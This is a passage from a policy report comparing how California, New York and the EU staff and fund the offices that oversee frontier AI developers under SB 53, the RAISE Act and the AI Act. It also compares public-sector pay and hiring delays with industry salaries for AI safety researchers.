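| AB 979, AI and cybersecurity guide | Cal OES | 2 | $717,000 | $359,000 |
| **SB 53** | California DOJ | 8 | $2.2 million | $275,000 |
| AB 853, AI transparency | California DOJ | 4 | $1.2 million | $300,000 |
| SB 41, pharmacy benefit managers | California DOJ | 3 | $883,000 | $294,000 |
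| AB 56, social media warning labels | California DOJ | 2 | $595,000 | $298,000 |
| Illegal online gambling | California DOJ | 3 | $1.1 million | $367,000 |

Cal OES has three positions for helping cities and counties plan how to rescue and shelter household pets during evacuations, and two for receiving reports of AI incidents. Comparing these numbers is a little unfair, because California has hundreds of cities and counties to advise and only a few frontier developers. But an emergency agency already has the skills to write procedures for pets, while staff who receive a report about a model that escaped its developer's control will need skills the agency has had no reason to hire for.

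DOJ received more positions for SB 53 than for any other new law for which the Senate committee gave a number, and twice as many as for AB 853, which mainly concerns the labelling of AI-generated images, video and audio. The Legislature evidently treated SB 53 as a substantial consumer-protection law and staffed it accordingly.

California's prisons will receive $2.2 million in 2026–27 for software that uses AI to help take notes in medical records, the same amount DOJ receives for SB 53. From 2028–29, the note-taking will cost $4.5 million a year, well above the combined cost of all ten SB 53 positions.

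If California filled all ten of its authorised positions, it would have about a seventh as many staff as the AI Office's two supervising units, which have 71, and it oversees many of the same companies. But the EU staff also work on many other parts of the AI Act, while California's positions are only for SB 53.

### The first six months

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but its funding began only in July. For those six months, developers had to report incidents to an agency that had no positions for receiving the reports.

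The delay at Cal OES stems from late amendments to the bill. The Legislature made many changes in September 2025, including one that turned the assessments of internal-use risk from public documents into confidential summaries for Cal OES, according to a committee analysis for the California Legislature. The Appropriations Committee had finished its cost analysis in August, and the governor's administration later told the Senate committee that the estimates left out the cost to Cal OES because of the late amendments. Lawmakers therefore passed the bill without an official estimate of what the agency receiving the filings would need, and the agency could not ask for staff until the next budget.

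Existing employees very probably did the work between January and June, in addition to their normal jobs. Public budget documents do not show which ones. DOJ was in an easier position because it already had a large staff of attorneys and could lend some of them to a new case. Before its illegal gambling team had its own funding, for example, attorneys from the section for Native American and tribal affairs brought some gambling cases "on a limited basis".

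The new posts will also take time to fill. The California Department of Technology planned a five-person procurement team for the same fiscal year. It expected to advertise by August 2026, hire between September and January, and have the team fully operational in April 2027. If Cal OES follows a similar schedule, its two new employees will arrive shortly before the first report to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027, or after that date, and somebody else will have to write much of the report.

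Agencies can advertise posts before the budget is approved. The Department of Technology did this in May for its own SB 53 post, noting that the post depended on budget approval. Cal OES and DOJ could have done the same, so some of the ten staff may have started in the summer.

### An eleventh post at the Department of Technology

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to review each year whether the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer are still suitable, and to recommend changes to the Legislature if they are not. These definitions determine which companies must file under the law.

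The governor asked for one permanent manager for this work and a one-time $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants. In April, the staff of the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026) recommended approving the request. The first review is due on the day the duty begins.

The work involves more technical analysis than that of the other ten posts, judging by their descriptions. The department is to assess the technical and social risks that frontier models pose to the state, follow federal and international standards, and consult researchers and companies. It has no power over developers and does not receive their filings. The manager is to be the main contact for Cal OES and the Attorney General, and so could informally help them understand an incident report.

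The California Department of Technology's job advertisement *Information Technology Manager II* (2026) is for an "Emerging Technology Program Manager" (the working title), who will spend only part of their time on frontier models. The job covers research on frontier AI and the implementation of AI safety laws, but also the state government's own AI strategy and its adoption of AI tools.

### Two proposals for expertise inside the government

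California's Legislature has considered two ways to build a permanent staff of AI experts. One would have placed them in a new division that examined developers' reports, and the other with the Attorney General.

The first was the Frontier Model Division. The spring 2024 version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), the predecessor of SB 53, would have created it within the Department of Technology. Developers would have sent the Division an annual report certifying their compliance. The Division would have had to review these reports and publish a summary of its findings. It could have charged fees for this work, and the fees would have gone into a separate fund.

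This design would have filled two of the gaps in SB 53 by legally requiring officials to read what all covered developers submitted each year and by making the developers pay for it. The Division would still have depended on the Legislature, because it could spend the fees only after the Legislature had approved the amount in the budget. Fees also do not guarantee that experts will apply for state jobs, which depends more on the pay than on where the money comes from. But a Division with a steady income and one clear task could have offered specialists several years of relevant work, which is hard to do with a budget for two people and a reporting portal.

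Legislators removed the Division from SB 1047 before they passed it. A later version of the bill relied more on the Attorney General, who would have had access to developers' safety protocols. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a new approach, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The group recommended third-party assessments, so the July 2025 version of SB 53 required developers to have an outside auditor check every year whether they were following their own safety protocols. The duty was to start only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the committee's *SB 53*. The final law dropped the audits and doesn't require anyone to check a framework, although less than two years earlier California had planned to use government reviewers.

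The second proposal, the California Legislature's *SB 69*, would have required the Attorney General to build internal expertise in AI, including its uses, risks and effects on civil rights. DOJ would have had to name a team or office responsible for legal and policy questions about AI, and to recruit or train people for it. The department would also have reported to the Legislature every year from 2027, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 69* (2025).

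Two policy committees approved SB 69 with no votes against, and it reached the Appropriations Committee on 20 August 2025, the same day as SB 53. It very probably did not become law that year. The governor's January 2026 budget requested money for DOJ to implement eight recently enacted laws, but SB 69 was not among them. DOJ's part of the final budget agreement does not mention it either, although a team required to report in 2027 would have needed staff by then.

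SB 69 would have done less for the supervision of frontier developers than the Frontier Model Division would have. The bill's experts would have covered all uses of AI, and most cases that reach an attorney general concern matters such as discriminatory hiring software or fraud. The bill itself provided no money. But the experts would have worked in the office that decides whether to sue, so an attorney who suspected that a safety framework was misleading could have asked a colleague before paying a consultant. As things stand, the eight SB 53 staff will have to recognise suspicious technical claims themselves or rely on somebody outside the department to point them out.

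### The case for a small staff

SB 53 requires developers to publish information and sets penalties for violations. It does not require the state to approve models or certify that they are safe, so it needs fewer officials than a law that requires an official to read and approve every document.

Outsiders can do much of the work of reading published frameworks, at no cost to the state. Academics, journalists, competitors and safety organisations all have reasons to study them, and some know far more about AI than anyone the state is likely to hire. If a developer's framework promises a certain test before each release and its transparency report omits that test, an outsider can notice and tell DOJ, which then needs attorneys more than engineers.

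DOJ can also add staff for a large case. In the 2024–25 fiscal year it spent $20.4 million on litigation against the federal government, and by early 2026 it expected to need $34 million for the following year. The Legislature responded with more money, and it also raised the antitrust budget from $8 million a year under the 2023 budget to $14.3 million in 2026–27. A case against a frontier developer would resemble an antitrust case in some ways, because the defendant would be wealthy and much of the expert evidence would be disputed. It makes little sense to employ a large team before such a case arises.

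The state would also have to pay a permanent staff of specialists in years without serious incidents, when they might have little to do. Nobody knew when SB 53 passed how many reports would arrive, so it would be sensible to start with ten positions and add more after the first annual report.

These arguments do not apply to the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, which outsiders cannot read. A developer's employees might notice that a summary was misleading, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. But the September 2025 amendments removed that protection for contractors, who sometimes test models and may know the results.

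The lean design also works poorly for incident reports. Cal OES can't wait for academics to notice that a report is incomplete, because they never see it, and a delay of weeks could matter if a model is still running. Extra money for a lawsuit arrives months too late to help the person who has to decide, the day a report comes in, whether it is alarming.

SB 53's low penalties are another difficulty. A law with few inspectors can still deter companies if the fines are so large that even a small chance of one is worth avoiding. The Legislature cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million in September 2025. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue per violation, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. The EU's maximum fine is at least fifteen times as high.

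DOJ's SB 53 team costs $2.1 million a year, so the state would have to win the maximum penalty for more than two violations annually to recover its cost. Enforcement does not need to pay for itself, and the damage to a company's reputation could easily be worse than the fine. Customers and investors would take notice if a court found that a developer had lied about a catastrophic risk, but the state would first have to find the lie and prove it.

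## New York: the oversight office in the Department of Financial Services

New York has named one full-time employee of the DFS office, a lawyer it appointed in September 2026. The state has reportedly budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act, nearly four times what California spends on SB 53 in a year, but as of September it had not said how many people would work in the office. Large developers must contribute to the office's costs, but the Act does not specify how to divide those costs among them or when the first payment is due.

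### The office's tasks

The RAISE Act gives the DFS office more to do than SB 53 gives Cal OES. Like the Californian agency, it must receive and review incident reports and store the confidential summaries of internal-use risk. It also has several tasks that Cal OES does not have, according to the New York State Senate's text of the amended law:

- It registers large developers and publishes a list of those that have filed. A company's disclosure statement gives its names, its offices and three contact people. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the past five years.
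- It writes regulations to implement the Act, and may consider asking developers for more information, for example after an incident.
- It holds the hearings that must precede a fine for a missing or false registration.
- The department divides the cost of this work among the large developers and collects their payments.

Both states also let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the state has approved that standard as equivalent or stricter. In New York, the office must decide whether a federal standard qualifies and withdraw its approval if the standard no longer does.

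Much of this work suits a financial regulator. Banking supervisors routinely check who owns a company, and comparing a federal reporting rule with a state one is legal work.

The computing threshold for registration counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. If a company near the threshold does not register, the office would need someone who can estimate how much computing power went into its models. Infobae reported when the portal opened that a spokesperson gave no details of how the state would act against companies that do not register.

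The deadlines spread the work over more than a year:

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2026 | The registration portal opens |
| 1 January 2027 | The Act takes effect, developers must have registered, and the 72-hour rule for incidents applies |
| 30 April 2027 | Summaries of internal-use risk for the first quarter of 2027 |
| 1 January 2028 | The office's first annual report |

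The April date is based on the 30-day deadline that the National Law Review reports. The annual report must contain anonymised information about the incidents the office has reviewed, along with any changes to the law it recommends.

Incident reports are the most urgent task because the first could arrive on New Year's Day. The office therefore needs someone on duty by then who can understand one, while staff to analyse a year's worth of reports can come later.

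### What the Attorney General does instead

The Attorney General can seek the Act's larger penalties for four kinds of violation by a large developer: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and breaking its own safety framework. Under the Act, she does not have to wait for the oversight office to refer a case. She can also get information through her own portal for whistleblowers from technology companies, which her office publicised in September, according to Spangler.

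Because of this division, the DFS office can manage without a team of trial lawyers, but it still needs staff who can recognise which filings to refer.

Neither authority has much power over smaller frontier developers, because the Act's penalties apply only to large ones. The law firm Davis Polk also describes both authorities' enforcement powers as applying to large developers. The Attorney General might still be able to use another law against a small company that concealed an incident, because the Act leaves other legal duties in place.

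### Staff and budget

Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting superintendent, presented the plan for DIGIT to legislators on 26 February (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). She described it as a "stand-alone office supported by DFS" that would become the state's central authority on digital safety. Her testimony includes no headcount or budget for the office.

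Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on 21 September. Gilman is the deputy director for the RAISE Act and was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California. Spangler describes him as a technology lawyer who also teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school. He knows how companies organise themselves to follow rules, which is useful for an office that has to set up a filing system in a few months. But nothing in his background suggests that he has tested AI models, so he probably does not count as technical staff.

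DFS employees with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act when Gilman started, and more full-time staff were to join "in the coming weeks and months", according to local radio station WRFA's report on the announcement, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state's IT agency and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services were also helping. The report doesn't give staff numbers for any of these groups or mention a director above Gilman.

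New York's state budget includes $10.4 million for building IT systems and forming a team to monitor compliance, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a report on the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua. The same report says that the administration had not specified the office's final size. The $10.4 million figure is second-hand, so it warrants some caution.

In California's budget, each SB 53 position costs between $275,000 and $309,000, including overheads. At those rates, $10.4 million would pay for about 34 to 38 people for a year if none of it went on IT, or 17 to 19 if half did. Both ranges are well above California's ten positions, but New York may have authorised far fewer posts than the money could cover.

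Any future headcount for DIGIT may overstate the number of staff who supervise frontier developers. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the governor proposed the office to coordinate the state's work on online safety, social media, algorithmic pricing, AI-generated performers and chatbots. Some employees may therefore work on subjects such as children's use of social media and never read a frontier developer's filing. Gilman's title refers only to the RAISE Act, which is consistent with an office that has several branches.

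The new research centre at Binghamton University is also separate from the DFS office. It is due to bring together 80 experts from across the state, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026), but they do not count towards the office's staff because they are not DFS employees.

### How developers will pay for the office

Large developers must pay "pro rata shares" that cover all the operating expenses of administering the Act, including indirect costs (presumably items such as rent and shared IT). Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although the office must also handle their incident reports.

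"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. The department could use revenue, the number of frontier models or some other measure, or simply charge every company the same amount. The choice matters a great deal to the smaller companies among those that pay. In an invented example, the office costs $10 million a year and four large developers share the bill:

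| Developer | Annual revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $2.5 million | $6 million |
| B | $30 billion | $2.5 million | $3 million |
| C | $9 billion | $2.5 million | $0.9 million |
| D | $1 billion | $2.5 million | $0.1 million |

With equal shares, developer D pays 0.25 percent of its revenue and developer A about 0.004 percent. With shares by revenue, both pay 0.01 percent. Under the Act, the revenue used to determine whether a developer is large includes the income of its affiliates. If the department used the same figure to set the shares, a company that earned most of its money from advertising or retail would pay for most of the office, even if it had trained only one frontier model.

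None of these sums is large for companies of this size. If companies do dispute them, they will more likely contest how they are calculated, as large online platforms did when they challenged their EU supervisory fees.

The first payment cannot be due before 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. The department also needs to know which companies have registered before it can divide the costs among them, so the money will probably arrive later than that. Until then, the state has to pay for the office from its budget. The Act doesn't make clear whether the department can charge developers for what it spent on preparations in 2026.

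A developer that does not pay its assessments loses the right to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. After a hearing, the office can also order it to pay "an amount equal to the assessments owed". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets this as recovery of the debt, not an additional fine. On that reading, a company gains a little by paying late, unless the state takes the much more drastic step of stopping its operations.

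The assessments have a clear advantage over California's arrangement, because legislators looking for savings have less reason to cut an office whose costs the industry reimburses. Under the governor's January proposal, New York expected a budget gap of $6 billion in 2027–28 and $12.5 billion two years later, according to the New York State Senate Democratic Majority's *Staff Analysis of the 2026-27 Executive Budget* (2026). But the provision does not set a minimum number of staff, and developers would pay less if the office were small.

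The assessment also covers only the RAISE Act. DIGIT cannot use it to charge AI developers for work on social media or pricing algorithms, so the office will have to track which employees work on which law. The assessment probably doesn't pay for the Attorney General's new AI unit either, since the department sets it to cover the cost of administering the Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as a share of the DFS office's expenses.

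### Readiness in early December 2026

About a month before the Act takes effect, the state's announcements suggest that the office has made more progress on its systems than on its staffing. Developers have about seven weeks between the portal's opening and the registration deadline. This follows a two-stage timetable meant to give companies time to adapt, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The office has the same seven weeks to find faults in the portal before developers rely on it to report incidents.

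The department has also published guidance on when the 72 hours begin and when the quarterly summaries are due. The National Law Review's compliance guide, written after 17 November, cites this guidance but no regulations. The guide says assessment payments "require attention" but gives no amount or date. The office has therefore probably not yet written rules on how it divides its costs or whether developers must send it their safety frameworks.

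Reporting can begin without regulations because the duties to report incidents and submit summaries come directly from the statute, and guidance is enough to explain a deadline. A lack of staff would be harder to work around. If the office hired several people in October and November, as the September announcement suggested it would, the new staff had a few weeks to learn the job. If it did not, Gilman and colleagues on loan from other parts of DFS will handle the first reports.

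### The virtual currency team as a precedent

DFS has built a specialist team for a new technology before. It licenses and supervises companies that deal in virtual currencies such as bitcoin. Asrow, who now oversees the RAISE office as acting superintendent, ran this work for four years before taking that post in October 2025. She told legislators that in those years the department tripled the team's headcount, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions.

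Her testimony does not give the team's size before or after the expansion, so tripling could mean growing from 5 people to 15 or from 20 to 60. She also gives no figure for the backlog of licence applications, which would show whether the larger team kept up with its work. Her example of the department's Insurance Frauds Bureau has the same limitation. The bureau increased its headcount by 28 percent in six months, which shows that DFS can hire fairly quickly when it wants to, but in a team of ten that would be only about three more people.

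An amended budget bill from the legislature's 2021–22 session requires virtual currency companies that DFS regulates to pay assessments towards the department's operating expenses, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The RAISE Act uses much the same funding method. The virtual currency team grew in the years after that bill, so the new money may have helped, though Asrow did not mention it in her account of the expansion.

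The comparison is weaker for hiring. A virtual currency company holds customers' money and has to guard against fraud and money laundering, problems that bank supervisors already know. DFS could therefore combine a few specialists in the technology with many employees who already knew financial regulation. It has no similar group of employees who know how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Its existing expertise is most relevant in cybersecurity, which it has regulated at financial companies for almost a decade, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Its cybersecurity staff could assess how well a developer protects its model weights.

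The RAISE office also has much less time to grow than the virtual currency team had. That team started from an existing group and tripled over up to four years. The RAISE office made its first full-time hire about three months before the law took effect, and it will compete for AI specialists with companies that pay far more than the state.

The two teams also have different powers. A virtual currency company needs a licence, and DFS examines the companies it supervises. A large AI developer must file a disclosure statement before it operates in New York, but the Act doesn't give the office power to reject a properly completed statement because the company's models seem dangerous. The Act also doesn't provide for examinations. The office could write new rules to ask for more documents, but it would still find less than a team that can inspect companies.

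This difference also affects who notices a staff shortage. When a licensing team is too small, companies wait longer to start business, so they have a reason to complain to the governor or even support higher fees. If the RAISE office falls behind on its reading, no developer has to delay a product. The companies that pay for the office might prefer it to stay small, because more staff would mean a higher bill and closer attention to their filings.

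## Hiring technical staff against industry salaries

A technology specialist with five years' experience starts at the AI Office in Brussels on a basic salary of about 60,000 euros a year. OpenAI advertises safety research jobs at $380,000 to $500,000, five to seven times as much, plus equity. The UK's AI Security Institute pays up to £145,000 by adding a special allowance to civil-service salaries. Some researchers would accept the AI Office's lower salary, but they must also be EU citizens, wait months for an answer and start on a one-year contract.

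### What public bodies pay

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the notice for the contract posts planned for 2027, places technology specialists in function group IV, the highest of four pay groups for contract agents. It states no salary, but contract agents at EU bodies share a pay scale, and the starting grade depends on experience:

| Experience | Grade | Basic pay per month | Basic pay per year | In dollars |
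|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 13 | €4,449 | €53,400 | $63,000 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 | €60,400 | $71,000 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 | €77,300 | $91,000 |

The monthly amounts, in force since 1 July 2025, come from *Remuneration* (2025), the pay table of Fusion for Energy, the EU's nuclear fusion body. The experience bands come from the European Defence Agency's *Salaries contract agents*. Dollar conversions use the same exchange rates as Transformer's figures from autumn 2025, $1.18 to the euro and $1.35 to the pound.

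Allowances can raise these amounts substantially. Recruits who move from another country receive an expatriation allowance of 16 percent, and parents receive extra for each child. The unofficial guide euemployment.eu gives the example of a grade 14 contract agent in Brussels. A single person who already lives there gets the basic 5,034 euros a month before deductions, while a married colleague from abroad with two children gets about 7,460 euros, or 48 percent more.

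EU staff also pay little tax. *The AI Office is hiring*, a page the nonprofit Future of Life Institute runs on artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimated monthly take-home pay in the 2024 recruitment round for specialists who moved to Brussels with a partner. Those with two years' experience would get about 4,180 euros, and those with more than five years about 4,670 euros, or 6,170 euros if they had two small children. More recently, *Monthly salaries examples*, from the EU's anti-money-laundering authority (AMLA), put monthly take-home pay at about 4,330 euros for a contract agent with under five years' experience and the expatriation allowance.

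The UK institute pays considerably more. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for its cyber and autonomous systems team, current in November 2026, gives a salary for each level of seniority:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £40,850 | £24,150–34,150 | £65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | £48,540 | £36,460–46,460 | £85,000–95,000 |
| 5 | £63,165 | £41,835–51,835 | £105,000–115,000 |
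| 6 | £76,475 | £48,525–58,525 | £125,000–135,000 |
| 7 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 |

The allowance adds 59 to 96 percent to the base salary. The institute places the job outside the government's normal pay framework for digital staff because the job requires expertise in frontier AI safety.

California's budget documents list a cost per position instead of a salary. The state would most likely hire an AI specialist into one of its general IT job classes, as it does the manager at the Department of Technology. Pay in such broad classes is unlikely to follow the market for AI researchers.

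New York's reported budget doesn't reveal a salary either, because by September the state had not given the number of posts.

### What developers pay for similar work

Frontier developers employ people to do much of the work that a supervisor's technical staff would have to check. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) describes a job attacking the company's own products to find weaknesses before criminals do. Its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* describes a job building and evaluating autonomous systems of the kind an adversary might use.

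OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* role covers the risk of losing control of a model, and its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role includes building tests for dangerous behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) requires three years' experience in software or machine learning. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London*, based in the same city as the UK institute, was open in January 2026.

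| Employer and job | Place | Advertised salary | In dollars | Multiple of AI Office grade 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, technology specialist, grade 14 | Brussels | €60,400 | $71,000 | 1 |
| AI Security Institute, cyber and autonomy | London | £65,000–145,000 | $88,000–196,000 | 1.2–2.7 |
| Google DeepMind, safety and alignment | US | $174,000–253,000 | Same | 2.4–3.5 |
| Anthropic, alignment science | London | £250,000–270,000 | $338,000–365,000 | 4.7–5.1 |
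| Anthropic, safeguards red team | US | $320,000–405,000 | Same | 4.5–5.7 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement safety | San Francisco, London | $380,000–500,000 | Same | 5.3–7.0 |
| Anthropic, frontier red team | San Francisco | $320,000–850,000 | Same | 4.5–11.9 |

The second OpenAI job has the same salary range as the first. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations* job, advertised in April 2026, has a salary range within $1,000 of the company's other one.

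These ratios overstate the gap for some candidates, because they leave out the EU's allowances and low tax, and San Francisco is an expensive place to live. But taxes alone cannot close the gap. An OpenAI researcher who lost half of a $380,000 salary to tax, a deliberately high assumption, would keep $190,000, or about 161,000 euros. That is still more than twice the estimated take-home pay of an experienced AI Office specialist with two children, and almost three times that of one without children.

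Comparing jobs in the same city avoids most of these problems. Anthropic's lowest London salary is 1.7 times the UK institute's highest and more than twice what the institute pays at level 5. By June 2026, the job board Built In was listing Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role at 260,000 to 370,000, presumably in pounds, so the gap in London seems to have grown within a few months.

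Google DeepMind's salaries are much closer to what a government can pay. The UK institute's top salary, about $196,000, falls within DeepMind's US salary range. DeepMind also offers a target bonus of 15 percent, or $26,000 to $38,000.

California's Department of Justice has a budget of $275,000 per position, and the state's Office of Emergency Services has $309,000. These amounts have to cover all the costs of a position, yet both are below $320,000, the lowest salary in Anthropic's two American job notices.

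Equity, meaning shares in the employer or rights to them, comes on top of the salary, but the notices do not give the amount. Employees usually receive shares in stages over several years and lose the rest if they leave, so the value depends on how long they stay and what the company is worth by then. Google DeepMind warns applicants that its grants are discretionary and not guaranteed. Its parent company, Alphabet, has a public share price, but shares in an unlisted company have no daily price, and employees may be able to sell them only when the company allows it.

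Transformer reported in 2025 that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. If that means $1 million a year, the package would be 14 times the AI Office's basic pay at grade 14, and someone with a $500,000 salary would get the other half in equity and bonuses.

### Recruitment at the AI Office since 2024

The Commission opened its first call for technology specialists in early 2024, with a deadline of 27 March. Applicants needed a master's degree in a technical subject and at least one year of experience, and experience with model evaluations was an advantage. The Commission planned to hold interviews from late spring to autumn. Transformer reports another hiring round in July. The Office hired its 27 technology specialists through these two rounds.

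On 12 December 2024, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) announced two more calls, for legal and policy officers. It described the March call for technology specialists as still "undergoing recruitment", almost nine months after the deadline. Some of the 27 had probably started by then, but others who applied in March were evidently still waiting.

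The Office appears to have missed its hiring target for 2025. The next large call for applications opened in July 2026 and closed on 8 September. It covers the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027, which are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The notice doesn't list the number of posts for each profile. Applicants could register for only one profile, so the Commission should know how many applied as technology specialists.

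The Commission now describes the technical job in much more detail than in 2024. It lists ten kinds of specialist, including people who can test models, attack their safeguards, protect model weights or forecast AI progress. It also lists experts in a particular risk, such as chemical and biological weapons or loss of control, who would fill a gap in a unit whose known strength is cybersecurity. The notice sets no minimum years of experience for technology specialists, although legal officers need at least two.

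### Two senior posts that stayed empty

The AI Safety unit in the European Commission's AI Office had no permanent head from its creation in mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the Office, ran the unit in the meantime, according to tportal. The unit published the Code of Practice during that period. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported on 19 December 2025 that Delescluse had been chosen to lead the unit. Delescluse took over in January.

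The search for a lead scientific adviser took about as long. The adviser was to lead the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, particularly testing and evaluation. The Commission advertised the post in November and December 2024, and in May 2025 Euronews reported that it was still empty despite "dozens of applications". It was still empty when Bertuzzi wrote in December 2025. The Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate by the end of July 2026, so the appointment came between 12 and 20 months after applications closed.

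A little more than 100 days after the Office was set up, the think tank Centre for Future Generations criticised both vacancies in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. It contrasted them with the early progress of similar bodies elsewhere. In less than three months, the UK institute had hired people with a combined 50 years' experience at frontier developers. The American institute had appointed the researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety in about the same time.

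Low pay is one possible reason for the delays. OpenAI offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity for its Head of Preparedness, who oversees testing of new models for dangerous capabilities, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000*. But the Commission received dozens of applications for the adviser's job and still took more than a year to fill it, which suggests either that few applicants were suitable or that the selection was very slow. It eventually chose a long-serving official as head of unit, so it did not have to attract someone from industry for that job.

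### Obstacles other than pay

The AI Office requires candidates to be EU citizens and to know two official EU languages. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is "very small" and that experts often move to the United States for higher pay. Officials may also feel pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was an unwritten political preference rather than a formal rule, but it could still count against a qualified German or French candidate if the Office already had many staff from that country.

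The UK institute can consider applicants of almost any nationality for many technical jobs, and Anthropic sponsors visas. A researcher from India, Canada or the United States can therefore apply to either employer but not to the AI Office.

Uuk, who follows the Office for the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Someone who applied for a 2027 post by the September deadline might start between January and December 2027, about four to fifteen months later. Applicants fill in a form and register separately in the EU's general recruitment database. When a post becomes free, the Commission searches its list of applicants and invites the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. The posts also depend on the budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

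The initial contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to up to six. This could put off people with families or secure academic posts, who would have to move to Brussels without knowing whether they could stay. It also limits how much experience the Office can keep. If the six-year limit applies to the technology specialists from the 2024 rounds, those who arrived in early 2025 will have to leave by early 2031 unless they find another kind of contract, even though they would by then be among the few people with years of practice in enforcing rules on frontier models.

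The 2027 posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules, which the notice does not explain. These rules could matter most for candidates from frontier developers. An official who owned shares in OpenAI probably could not take part in a decision to fine the company, and might have to sell the shares or stay out of its cases. Selling may be difficult if the company is unlisted. In a unit of about 40 people, each official who can't work on a major developer's cases makes the work harder to organise.

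The UK institute requires a criminal record check and basic security clearance before anyone starts, and strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. Some jobs require more. In its notice, the EU AI Office asks for character references but does not mention security clearance.

The Office's location in Brussels is also a disadvantage. Pal noted that European experts who stay in Europe tend to choose cities such as London, Paris, Cambridge or Amsterdam over Brussels. The UK institute has its main office in London and lets staff work from several other British cities and occasionally from abroad.

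In California and New York, by contrast, specialists would not have to move far to work for the state, but they could also take a developer's offer without moving. Anthropic and OpenAI recruit in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind lets applicants for its safety job choose New York.

### Who joins, and who leaves

Public bodies have still hired good people. The AI Office has recruited from Oxford, Google and the UK institute. The UK institute itself hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI.

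The AI Office's salaries are far more competitive with universities' than with frontier developers'. Transformer called them decent by academic standards, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said almost any other sector would consider them good. An engineer at a frontier developer would give up most of their income by joining the Office. A postdoctoral researcher may not take a pay cut, so the length of the contract and the wait to be hired could matter more to them than the salary.

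The employers' advertisements emphasise influence and interesting work. The UK institute offers pre-release access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power, the chance to publish and freedom from "product pressure". The 2024 page for AI Office applicants stressed that the Office would have real enforcement powers and not depend on companies' goodwill. That argument has become stronger since those powers took effect in August 2026. Advertisements don't prove why anyone accepted a job, but people who took a large pay cut must have had some reason other than money.

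Evidence on departures is thin. Besides Schellaert and the two people who moved to the UK institute in 2025, Bertuzzi mentioned a recent departure that would lead to further leadership changes. The two who moved are less than 2 percent of an office of 125, but if both were among the 27 technology specialists, they would be 7 percent of that group. Transformer's count is based on LinkedIn posts, so it misses anyone who did not announce a move on LinkedIn.

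The UK institute is also a public employer, so the moves there show that the AI Office could have kept those staff, or at least competed for them, on terms that a public budget can afford. Staff who leave for Anthropic, by contrast, may want more money than any government could pay.

### Remedies

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*, a list of policies for Europe, recommends hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. The cost would be modest because a supervisor needs few such people. Twenty specialists at OpenAI's lowest advertised salary would cost about 6.4 million euros a year, 4.4 million more than at the Commission's average cost for contract staff. That increase is less than 8 percent of the supervisory fees the Commission charged large online platforms for 2025.

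The pay rules are harder to change than the budget. Baneth described the EU's pay scales as rigid, and Dagens PS blames them for much of the slow recruitment. With an exception for AI experts, some contract agents would earn several times as much as the lawyers working on the same case, and cybersecurity and competition experts could reasonably ask for the same exception.

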